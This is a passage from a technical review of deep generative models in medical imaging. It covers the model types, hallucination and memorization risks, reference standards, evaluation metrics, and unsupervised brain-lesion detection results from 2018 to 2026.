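# Deep generative models in clinical medical imaging: the obstacles researchers have found

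## What generative models do with medical images

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of a set of images (which patterns occur and how often) and can then produce new images from it. In medicine, the images are mostly X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and positron emission tomography (PET). Researchers use the models to make synthetic scans, to clean up or convert real ones, and to detect abnormal tissue. Much of the models' appeal comes from the scarcity of medical images. Friedrich, Frisch and Cattin (2024), in *Deep Generative Models for 3D Medical Image Synthesis*, point out that scans take time and money, that CT and PET expose patients to radiation, and that privacy concerns make the results hard to share.

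Researchers repeatedly encounter four obstacles when they try to bring these models into hospitals. A model can reproduce scans from its training set, exactly or with small changes, which researchers call memorization. It can fail on another hospital's scans because of domain shift, which means that the scanners, protocols or patient groups differ from those in the training data. Its output is hard to check against what is really in the patient. Good image-quality scores also do not guarantee that an image is useful for diagnosis.

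### How the models work

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks. An encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training draws the value at random as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that grows as the distribution of the codes moves away from a standard normal. For one number the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. The penalty makes generation possible by keeping the codes of real images in the region that standard normal noise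 covers, so the decoder can turn a fresh draw of noise into a plausible new image. VAEs train stably and generate images quickly, but the images are blurry, which *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to averaging over many possible outputs.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also consists of two networks, but they have opposed objectives. In the design of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between them, one step to make $D$ more accurate and one to make $G$'s images harder to tell from real ones:

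$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Goodfellow's team compared the generator, $G$, to counterfeiters and the discriminator, $D$, to the police. With unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generated distribution equals the real one and $D$ outputs ½ for every image. Training in practice is not guaranteed to reach this solution. If $G$ trains for too long between updates of $D$, it can map many different noise inputs to the same output, a failure now called mode collapse. With medical data, the worry is that a collapsed generator can leave out rare diseases entirely, even if every image it produces looks fine. GANs generate images quickly because sampling takes one pass through the generator.

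Diffusion models learn to undo damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added Gaussian noise to images over 1,000 steps. A formula gives the image at any step $t$ directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original and $\epsilon$ the noise. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks with each step, and on their schedule the weight on the original falls to about 0.006 by the last step. Training picks an image, a step and some noise at random, and adjusts the network to predict the noise from the noisy image. Sampling starts from pure noise and works backwards. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a fraction of it and adds a little fresh randomness, and this repeats 1,000 times. Diffusion models tend to give sharper images than VAEs and more varied ones than GANs, but generating each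 image takes many passes through the network. Later samplers need fewer passes, though the amount of computation is still a serious problem for three-dimensional scans.

A latent diffusion model reduces computation by removing noise from a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder and then a diffusion model on its latent codes. To generate an image, the diffusion model denoises a random code step by step, and the decoder turns the finished code into a full image in one pass. *CONFLUX* (2026), which generates chest CTs, compresses each block of 512 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) into 16 numbers. Rombach and colleagues intended their compression to drop only detail that people cannot perceive, but they worked with everyday photographs. A radiologist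 may need that sort of detail, such as a hairline fracture or a few specks of calcium in a breast. The decoder fills in the lost detail with patterns typical of its training images. Part of its training objective rewards local realism, so the replacement looks sharp whether or not it is correct.

Newer systems often keep the compressed space but change how they generate codes in it. In rectified flow, a straight line connects a noise code $z_0$ to the code of a real image $z_1$, with $z_t = t z_1 + (1-t) z_0$. The network learns the velocity along this line, and sampling follows that velocity in far fewer steps. *MAISI-v2* (2025), which generates 3D scans, runs 33 times faster with this method, and *CONFLUX* also uses it. These systems still risk losing fine detail because they keep the autoencoder.

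All of these models can take an extra input, called a condition, such as a line of text, an outline of the organs or another scan of the same patient. The condition largely determines what a hospital can do with the output.

### Three uses, and how an error reaches a patient

Pang and colleagues distinguish generating images that have no source image from translating existing images. The distinction matters clinically because errors reach patient care differently in each case.

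A synthetic image is a generated image that is meant to show no real patient. Researchers want such images for data sets that hospitals can share, and for training other models where real cases are few. For example, RoentGen is a latent diffusion model that generates chest X-rays from text prompts. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* proposes using such generators to add cases of pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. Doctors don't treat patients based on synthetic X-rays, so an error in one can affect care only through a model trained on it. Suppose most pneumothorax patients in the generator's training set had already received a chest drain, so it draws a drain in every case. A classifier trained on its images may come to rely on the drain and miss patients who have not had one yet, who most need the diagnosis.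 The error is then hard to trace back to the generator, which is why Friedrich and colleagues want extra curation of generated images before anyone trains on them. Generators can also memorize real scans, which puts patients at risk if their scans appear in a supposedly anonymous data set.

An image-to-image model produces a new version of a real patient's image. It may denoise a low-dose CT, fill in missing data from a fast MRI scan, or convert an MRI to a CT so that a radiotherapy patient can skip the CT scan. *P^2-Gaussian* (2026) uses latent rectified flow to help reconstruct cone-beam CT, a type of CT common in radiotherapy rooms, from a few X-ray views. In reconstruction problems like this one, the scanner records $y = Ax + \epsilon$, where $x$ is the true image, $A$ describes the partial measurement and $\epsilon$ is noise. With too few measurements, many images fit the same $y$, and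 the generator supplies one that resembles its training data.

That choice is usually sensible, but when it is wrong, the result is a hallucination, in which the model adds a plausible structure or removes a real one without support in the patient's data. The error can directly affect the patient's care because the radiologist reads the altered scan. In radiotherapy, it may have an effect even if nobody reads the scan, since planning software calculates dose from the tissue densities in the CT, and an invented patch of bone changes the dose. Friedrich and colleagues note that a model converting an MRI to a CT cannot recover a detail if the MRI holds no trace of it, so whatever appears in its place is a guess.

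A model of normal anatomy, trained on healthy scans, produces a "pseudo-healthy" version of a patient's scan. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference map that should show only the abnormality. The dangerous error is copying a tumour into the pseudo-healthy version, because the map is then blank at that spot and a reader who trusts it may miss the tumour. The model can also redraw a healthy fold of the brain slightly differently, which raises a false alarm. Avoiding both errors is difficult because a model that follows its input closely tends to keep the tumour, while one that follows it loosely changes healthy tissue.

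### What counts as the truth

Judging whether any of these outputs is an error requires knowing what was in the patient, and clinical ground truth is the best available evidence of that. CLAIM, a reporting checklist for imaging studies that use AI, replaced the term with "reference standard" in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, and the more modest term suits the evidence. The main kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest, are pathology, follow-up, a paired scan, an expert's outline and a label taken from a written report. A kind ranks higher if it bears more directly on the tissue and depends less on someone's reading of the same image. However, a good paired CT can be stronger evidence than incomplete follow-up.

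*Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* covers 186 studies of AI for cancer diagnosis. Half of them, 93, used a definitive clinical standard, and 72 of those 93 used histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. But doctors take biopsies from lesions that already look suspicious. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, histology confirmed the malignant cases, while the benign labels relied on agreement between two radiologists. The breast ultrasound study *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* used pathology for the lesions that had a biopsy and two senior physicians for the rest. A cancer that looked harmless to everyone could therefore count as benign in either data set. For some diseases, even tissue is a doubtful standard. *The problem with the 'truth'*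 argues this for endometriosis, where surgery has known limits as a standard, with or without histology.

Follow-up can settle what an early image left open, through a later scan, a recurrence or the patient's survival. But patients drop out, and treatment changes the course of the disease that follow-up was supposed to reveal. *TRIAGE* warns that if some groups of patients get fewer diagnostic procedures, their disease will be underdiagnosed in the reference data, and a model that repeats this bias will look accurate.

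The natural test for an image-to-image model is to compare its output with a better scan of the same patient, such as a denoised low-dose CT with a full-dose one. Both scans have to show the body in the same state, but patients move and their conditions change. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, researchers checked X-rays of trauma patients against CT reports, and the delay between the X-ray and CT reports varied. If a model is meant to spare patients the second scan, routine use won't produce pairs to compare.

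Experts' outlines and readings are much easier to get, and researchers often use them when nothing stronger exists. *Annotation-free multi-organ anomaly detection in abdominal CT using free-text radiology reports* relied on radiologists' diagnoses because pathology was not available for every image. However, experts disagree. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* cites κ values from 0.24 to 0.63 for various findings on chest X-rays, where κ measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Taking a majority vote helps, but the majority can outvote the one reader who spotted something difficult and important.

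Labels taken from reports come last. They are attractive for training because software can extract them by the hundred thousand. But according to the same source, radiologists mostly write down what matters to the question they were asked and leave out findings that are borderline or call for no action. A report that doesn't mention a disease is therefore poor evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

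A synthetic image has no patient to biopsy or scan again, so nobody can establish whether a generated tumour is "correct". Researchers instead rely on expert opinion, on statistics over whole sets of images, or on results in the downstream task the images are meant to support, such as classifying a disease or outlining a tumour.

### The standard measures

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the evaluation of generative models into three levels: pixels, features and clinical use.

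At the pixel level, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares an output with a reference image of the same patient. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixels, and sets that against the highest possible intensity:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and higher is better. In an image of 256 × 256 pixels with intensities from 0 to 255, a model that leaves faint noise of about 5 grey levels everywhere has an MSE of 25 and a PSNR of about 34 decibels. A model that erases a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels that was 50 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, but gets every other pixel right, scores much better, with an MSE just under 1 and a PSNR of about 48 decibels.

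The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure inside a small window that slides over both images:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. Here $a$ and $b$ are matching windows in the two images, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the pixels in each, $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. Two identical images score 1. SSIM matches human perception better than PSNR does, but averaging over the windows can still hide a small lesion. Some researchers also compute SSIM between pairs of generated images to check their variety, in which case a low value is better.

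Synthetic images have no reference to match, so researchers compare whole sets. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes real and generated images through a feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers. It then fits a normal distribution to each set of lists and measures the distance between the two:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

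Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the means, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_s$ are the covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula simplifies to $(\mu_r - \mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_s)^2$. If that feature has mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in the real images, and mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in the generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Researchers treat a lower FID as better, although the value depends on the feature extractor and the number of images.

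Clinical-level measures score how well a model performs a task. The Dice score measures the overlap between a predicted outline and a reference outline. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels, a model outlines 80 and the two outlines share 60, the score is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or about 0.67. Large structures dominate the score, so a model that traces a 1,000-pixel tumour perfectly but misses a second one of 20 pixels still scores 0.99.

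Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test flags 90 of them along with 90 healthy patients, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but half of the flagged patients are healthy. Both figures depend on the test's threshold, and moving it raises one while lowering the other.

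The AUC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers who test models of normal anatomy often compute it over pixels, where a high value can mislead. If a tumour covers 1,000 pixels of a million-pixel image, an AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, nearly 50,000 normal pixels score higher than a given tumour pixel.

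## The 2018 brain-scan test and the obstacles researchers have listed since

A supervised model learns to find tumours from scans in which experts have outlined them, and someone has to draw new outlines for every other kind of lesion. In *Deep Generative Models in the Real-World*, Chen, Pawlowski and colleagues (2018) tested an alternative that needs no outlines for training. They trained generative models only on scans of healthy brains, then measured how well the models located tumours and stroke damage. Success depends on whether a model has captured the range of normal anatomy, which nobody can judge from a few of the brains it generates.

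### How the test worked

The healthy scans came from a Cambridge study of ageing that scanned 652 people aged 18 to 87. The tumour scans came from 285 patients in BraTS and the stroke scans from 220 patients in ATLAS, two public collections that include reference outlines of the lesions. The tumour scans were T2-weighted, an MRI setting in which tumours look brighter than their surroundings. The stroke scans were T1-weighted, a setting in which the lesions look darker and are easy to confuse with normal structures. Chen's team trained separate models for the two settings.

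The researchers first removed slices with no brain in them, cropped the rest, and rescaled each brain's intensities to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then trained an autoencoder on the healthy slices. At 128 × 128 pixels, the VAE compresses the 16,384 pixels of a slice into 256 numbers, and the researchers expected that a code this short, learned from healthy brains, could not represent a tumour. To test a patient, they encoded and decoded each slice, which should give a pseudo-healthy version of it. They subtracted this version from the original and flagged the pixels where the absolute difference exceeded a threshold. They then compared the flagged pixels with the reference outline.

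The team tried six kinds of autoencoder, including the VAE, a plain autoencoder, a denoising one that learns to clean up noisy inputs, and a Bayesian VAE that averages over many possible network weights. The fifth, the adversarial autoencoder, uses a discriminator, as in a GAN, to keep its codes close to the intended distribution. The sixth, the α-GAN, adds a second discriminator that compares scans with their reconstructions, which should make the reconstructions sharper.

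For comparison, the team also subtracted the average healthy brain from each scan, ran an older statistical method called a Gaussian mixture model, and trained a U-Net, a standard supervised network, on scans with outlined lesions. The AUC is calculated over pixels, and "best Dice" is the highest Dice score at any threshold the team tried.

| Method | Tumour AUC | Tumour best Dice | Stroke AUC | Stroke best Dice |
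|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average healthy brain | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| VAE, 128 pixels | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| VAE, 256 pixels | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian VAE, 128 pixels | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial autoencoder, 128 pixels | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
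| Adversarial autoencoder, 256 pixels | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| α-GAN, 128 pixels | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| α-GAN, 256 pixels | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| U-Net (supervised) | – | 0.80 | – | 0.50 |

The generative models found tumours, but not well. The 128-pixel VAE rated a random tumour pixel as more abnormal than a random normal pixel 69% of the time, compared with 65% for subtracting the average healthy brain. On stroke lesions, no autoencoder reached a best Dice score above 0.08, so no threshold separated the damage from normal tissue. Even the U-Net, which had learned from outlined examples, reached only 0.50 on stroke.

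The Gaussian mixture model had the highest AUC on both tasks. It treats the brightness $x$ of the pixel at location $j$ as coming from one of $K$ tissue types:

$$p_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k^{\,j}\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k)$$

Here $\phi_k^{\,j}$ is how common tissue $k$ is at that location, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and spread of its brightness. An extra class with a small constant probability covers pixels that don't fit any tissue. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method did well because it isn't fully unsupervised. They set the number of tissue types from anatomical knowledge. The method can also estimate each tissue's brightness from the patient's own scan, which may have made it less sensitive to differences between scanners.

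Yet on tumours the mixture model's best Dice was only about half the VAE's. The two measures can disagree because AUC averages over all pixels, while Dice depends on the ones that stand out most. Suppose a slice has 500 tumour pixels and 9,500 normal ones. One method ranks 200 of the tumour pixels above everything else and scatters the other 300 at random. Its AUC is 0.70, and flagging only those 200 gives a Dice score of 0.57. Another method ranks every tumour pixel above the same 80% of normal pixels and below the other 1,900. Its AUC is 0.80, but flagging any of the tumour means flagging those 1,900 normal pixels too, so its best Dice is 0.34. A radiologist would probably find the first method's map more useful, despite its lower AUC.

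### Why healthy-looking reconstructions were not enough

The α-GAN had the most components designed to produce sharp images, but it detected tumours slightly worse than the ordinary VAE. Chen and colleagues still recommended sharper reconstructions as a way to improve. That may not help, because according to *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024), as autoencoders get better at reconstructing images, they also get better at reconstructing the anomalies. The 2018 test can't confirm that this happened to the α-GAN, which also used a different kind of code and was more complicated to train. But it does show that a model designed to produce better-looking images isn't necessarily better at a clinical task.

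A model can replace a lesion with healthy tissue, as its designers hoped, and still fail to single it out. Chen and colleagues point out that a bright normal pixel can differ more from its reconstruction than a lesion pixel does. Suppose that fluid in a patient's brain has an intensity of 200, and the model blurs it to 160. A nearby tumour has an intensity of 130, and the model replaces it with healthy tissue at 100. The differences are 40 for the fluid and 30 for the tumour. A threshold of 35 flags only the fluid, and any threshold low enough to flag the tumour also flags the fluid.

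One remedy is to divide each difference by how much healthy people vary at that spot. If the standard deviation is 25 where the fluid is and 10 where the tumour is, the scores become 1.6 and 3.0, and the tumour now stands out. *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection* (2023) applied this correction to brain PET scans in which the researchers had simulated areas of low metabolism. The correlation between the difference map and the simulated damage rose modestly, from 0.44 to 0.49.

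The best Dice scores in the 2018 table are also optimistic, because the team used the reference outlines to choose each autoencoder's threshold. They tried about a thousand thresholds from 0 to 6 and kept the highest score. A hospital can't do this for a new patient, because it would need the outline that the model is supposed to provide. *Unsupervised Lesion Detection via Image Restoration with a Normative Prior* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, set thresholds on healthy scans instead. At thresholds meant to flag 1%, 5% and 10% of healthy pixels, the 128-pixel VAE scored 0.09, 0.19 and 0.26 on tumours and no more than 0.01 on stroke. The two papers prepared the scans differently, so the choice of threshold may not explain the whole drop from the 2018 scores of 0.42 on tumours and 0.08 on stroke.

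Domain shift is another complication. The healthy scans came from one project and the patients' scans from others, so a large difference at some pixel could reflect disease or just a different scanner. Separating the two would have required scans of healthy people on the same machines as the patients. Because all the 2018 test scans came from patients with known disease, such scans were also needed to measure how often the models raise false alarms in healthy people, which matters a great deal if a hospital wants to screen scans automatically.

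### Progress from 2020 to 2026

The 2020 paper also introduced a new method, aimed at a weakness of encoding and decoding. A lesion can disturb the whole code, in which case the decoder redraws healthy tissue elsewhere in the brain and creates false alarms. Chen and colleagues instead treated the patient's scan $Y$ as a healthy image $X$ plus a lesion, and searched for the healthy image directly:

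$$\hat{X} = \arg\max_X \left[ \text{ELBO}(X) - \lambda \lVert X - Y \rVert_{TV} \right]$$

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, which a VAE maximizes in training, measures here how well $X$ fits the distribution of healthy brains. The second term penalizes changes to the scan. It uses total variation (TV), which is larger for many scattered specks than for one continuous patch, so the search tends to remove something shaped like a lesion. The search starts from the patient's own scan and takes 500 small steps towards a higher total. The researchers looked for the weight $\lambda$ that altered healthy scans least, because a perfect method would not change them at all.

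This restoration method raised the AUC by 0.13 over the best autoencoder on both tasks, to 0.83 for tumours and 0.79 for stroke. With thresholds set at the 5% limit on healthy scans, its best versions reached Dice scores of 0.45 and 0.12, compared with 0.19 and 0.01 for the VAE. However, the 2020 comparison left out the Gaussian mixture model, which had reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.78 on the same two collections in 2018. By AUC, the new method therefore only brought deep generative models roughly level with the older technique.

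Many later systems use diffusion models. They add a limited amount of noise to the patient's scan, enough to hide a lesion, then remove the noise and fill in healthy tissue. Choosing the amount of noise brings back the conflict between removing the lesion and preserving healthy tissue, which *Patch2Loc* (Baker and Brockmeier, 2026) calls the "noise paradox". Patched diffusion models try to avoid this conflict by adding noise to one part of the slice at a time and using the rest as context. Conditioned diffusion models try to avoid it by using a compact summary of the original scan to keep the patient's normal appearance while removing the lesion.

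Patch2Loc, Baker and Brockmeier's method, uses a network trained on healthy brain slices to predict where in a slice a small patch came from. It flags tissue as suspicious when the prediction is wrong or uncertain, and it doesn't generate images. Baker and Brockmeier compared it with published methods on newer, larger versions of the two collections, with 1,152 tumour patients and 955 stroke patients. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

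| Method | Source | How the threshold was set | Tumour Dice | Stroke Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 128 pixels | Chen and colleagues, 2018 | Best possible, using the outlines | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| VAE, 128 pixels | Chen and colleagues, 2020 | On healthy scans, 5% limit | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Restoration, best version | Chen and colleagues, 2020 | On healthy scans, 5% limit | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| VAE | Baker and Brockmeier | Best possible, using the outlines | 0.33 | 0.16 |
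| Conditioned diffusion | Baker and Brockmeier | Best possible, using the outlines | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Patch2Loc | Baker and Brockmeier | Best possible, using the outlines | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| U-Net (supervised) | Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Trained on outlined lesions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

In 2018, the best unsupervised Dice was 0.38 below the U-Net's on tumours and 0.33 below it on stroke, where the mixture model was the best unsupervised method. The 2026 results are about 0.25 below the 2020 U-Net's on both. This is progress, but the comparison is rough because the patients differ and supervised methods have probably also improved since 2020. The VAE's scores also changed between the two versions of the collections, falling on tumours and doubling on stroke. Baker and Brockmeier's table allows a cleaner comparison, in which replacing a VAE with a conditioned diffusion model raised Dice by 0.23 on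 tumours and 0.09 on stroke.

Small lesions remain the main weakness. In the same comparison, no method scored above 0.15 on the scattered lesions of multiple sclerosis, or above 0.16 on white matter hyperintensities, small bright areas that are common in older brains. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a systematic scoping review, found the same pattern, with Dice scores often between 0.6 and 0.8 for large lesions but frequently below 0.3 for small or sparse ones. It also found that the methods did not yet match supervised models. A tool that mostly finds large tumours has limited value because radiologists are unlikely to overlook them.

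Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, ran a much larger test that fixed several weaknesses of the 2018 design. They trained six methods on nearly 3,000 healthy scans for each MRI setting, from six scanners. They set thresholds on 92 separate validation scans and included healthy people in the test. Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, and no method was best for every kind of lesion. Disyre, which learns to undo artificial anomalies that researchers add to healthy scans, performed best overall. For large lesions, a threshold fixed in advance usually worked about as well as the best possible one. The choice of threshold mattered much more for small lesions, where the methods perform worst, so best-case scores are least trustworthy for those lesions.

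The rate of false alarms differed considerably between three groups of healthy people, even though the thresholds came from a varied set of scans. All the methods also flagged more normal tissue in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. A hospital that used one threshold for everybody would therefore send healthy older patients for unnecessary checks more often than healthy younger ones. Adding more healthy training scans improved results only modestly, so Frotscher and colleagues conclude that the algorithms, not the amount of data, now limit performance.

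Researchers can avoid using the test scans' lesion outlines to choose a threshold by choosing it on separate validation scans. *Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2023) searched for the threshold with the best Dice on one group of patients and then applied it to another. But this still requires experts to outline lesions in the first group, and the approach was originally attractive because nobody would have to.

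Even a fixed threshold can make a comparison unfair. In *MIRTO*, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) trained four methods on the same healthy data, tested them on 312 tumour patients and re-scored the results under 15,552 reasonable combinations of evaluation choices. One method had a statistically significant lead in Dice at the thresholds set on validation scans, but the lead disappeared when the methods produced the same volume of false positives on the test patients. Suppose, for example, that two thresholds each allow 10 cubic centimetres of false positives on the validation scans, but on new patients one allows 14 and the other 8. The looser threshold will usually detect more tumour too, so its method can look better even if its map is no better.

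Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also found that the share of lesions counted as found depended far more on how a lesion and a hit were defined than on the method. The choice of method explained only 14% of the variation in that measure, but at least 95% of the variation in pixel-level AUC. A mix-up in the order of the image axes cut one diffusion model's pixel-level AUC from 0.873 to 0.583. A score for whole slices barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have missed the error. The team had used the same 312 patients to develop their evaluation protocol, and they call all their statistical tests exploratory. Still, their results are a good reason to distrust small differences in published rankings, particularly because papers that introduce new methods usually rank those methods first.

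### The obstacles that reviewers name

The 2018 paper ended with three technical problems: the quality of the reconstructions, the use of raw differences as a measure of abnormality, and the choice of threshold. Later reviews of generative models across medical imaging list a much broader range of obstacles. These reviews are useful as expert judgement about what goes wrong, but the weight they deserve depends partly on how the studies were selected.

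Ibrahim, Al Khalil and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Across Multiple Medical Modalities*, carried out the most transparent search. They searched three databases for work from January 2021 to November 2023 and included 249 papers, some of them on health records and medical text. Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, used 80 sources, 37 that they screened and 43 that they added as background. Their article includes a correction withdrawing an earlier claim that they had followed PRISMA, the standard reporting guideline for systematic reviews, and they now describe it as a narrative review. The 2024 chapter by Friedrich and colleagues and the 2025 survey by Zhou and colleagues are broad overviews that explain the obstacles through examples without counting how many studies met each one.

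All four reviews criticize the way researchers score images. Ibrahim and colleagues object that most studies rely on measures designed for everyday photographs. Friedrich and colleagues warn that scores such as FID lose their meaning when there are too few images, which is common in medicine. Babu and colleagues cite a comparison of GANs in which the scores sometimes differed from radiologists' judgments. Relying on expert opinion instead also has problems. Ibrahim and colleagues found that studies often asked only one to three experts and didn't explain how they had picked the images to show them.

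Heavy computing requirements also appear in all four, with different consequences. Friedrich and colleagues say that hospitals can hardly train large models themselves. Zhou and colleagues are concerned about speed, since a delay of a few seconds can affect decisions during surgery. Ibrahim and colleagues note that limited memory leads researchers to generate scans in small patches, which can introduce artificial features. In lesion detection, any such feature could become a false alarm.

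Friedrich, Zhou, Babu and their respective colleagues worry about hallucination. Zhou and colleagues say that standard measures may not detect an invented structure, and they describe attempts to flag doubtful regions with confidence maps or by comparing the outputs of several models. Friedrich and colleagues also caution that releasing a trained model may compromise patients' privacy, even if the hospital doesn't release the scans. Few researchers seem to check for this risk. Ibrahim and colleagues tabulate 24 studies that generated optical coherence tomography images (light-based scans used mostly on the eye) and credit only one with a privacy evaluation.

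The reviews also agree that good data are scarce, but they mean different things by it. Ibrahim and colleagues report that most studies trained on at most several hundred samples, often private ones, which makes it hard to know whether the results would hold elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues are more concerned about who is missing from the data, and give the example of a model trained on CT scans of adults that works poorly on children. Frotscher and colleagues found that extra healthy scans helped only modestly. This suggests that missing groups may be a harder problem to fix than small datasets, because more scans of the same kinds of people won't prepare a model for scans of others.

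Some obstacles have little to do with image generation itself and became prominent only as hospitals began to consider using these systems. Friedrich and colleagues ask what should happen if a patient withdraws from a study after a model has trained on their scans. Deleting the scans doesn't remove their influence on the model, and methods for "unlearning" them still need work in medical imaging. Zhou and colleagues note that if a generated image misleads a doctor, it is unclear whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor is liable. They add that a model has to work with a hospital's existing software without slowing staff down. Babu and colleagues place diffusion models at the research stage and describe the regulatory position of GANs as unclear.

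These reviews don't draw on independent evidence, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation. Ibrahim and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues both cite the same early diffusion models for 3D scans, including a 2023 model by Khader and colleagues. Only two experts had rated the quality of that model's images. Babu and colleagues base their section on generative imaging on six works. By their own descriptions, only two of the six ran experiments, and the others are reviews, introductions or discussions of governance. If five reviews repeat a warning from the same two experiments, the evidence is still only two experiments, and a mistake in either would carry over into all five reviews.

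Reviews also give little indication of how serious an obstacle is. A reviewer can list hallucination after reading about a single striking case, whether it affects one scan in ten or one in a million. Estimating such rates requires dedicated studies, such as privacy audits, tests at other hospitals and experiments with radiologists. Researchers have now published enough primary studies on the benefit of synthetic training images for a 2026 systematic review to cover 160 of them.

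## What theory says about copied patients and invented anatomy

Better engineering can fix some failures of generative models, but copying patients and inventing anatomy can happen even in a model that meets its training objective perfectly. In such a model, these failures come from the objective itself or from gaps in the scanner's data, as two short derivations show.

### Why a perfectly trained model copies

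Ho's network predicts the noise in an image, which amounts to estimating the clean original. Let $x$ be a real image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Training minimizes the squared error, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x$, weighted by their probability given $x$. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls this the optimal denoiser.

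If the model could train on every possible patient, the average would run over all of them. In practice it trains on $N$ images, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and only those could have produced the noisy input. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each is proportional to the density of the noise that would turn it into $x$. The ideal denoiser is therefore

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(-\lVert x - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}$$

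Suppose a scan is a single number and the training set holds two patients, at 0 and 10. The noise level is 1 and the noisy input is 3. The unnormalized weights are $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011, for the first patient and $e^{-24.5}$, or about 0.00000000002, for the second. The output is about 0.00000002, almost exactly the first patient's value. A real person might well have a value of 3, but the ideal denoiser treats 3 as the first patient's value plus noise.

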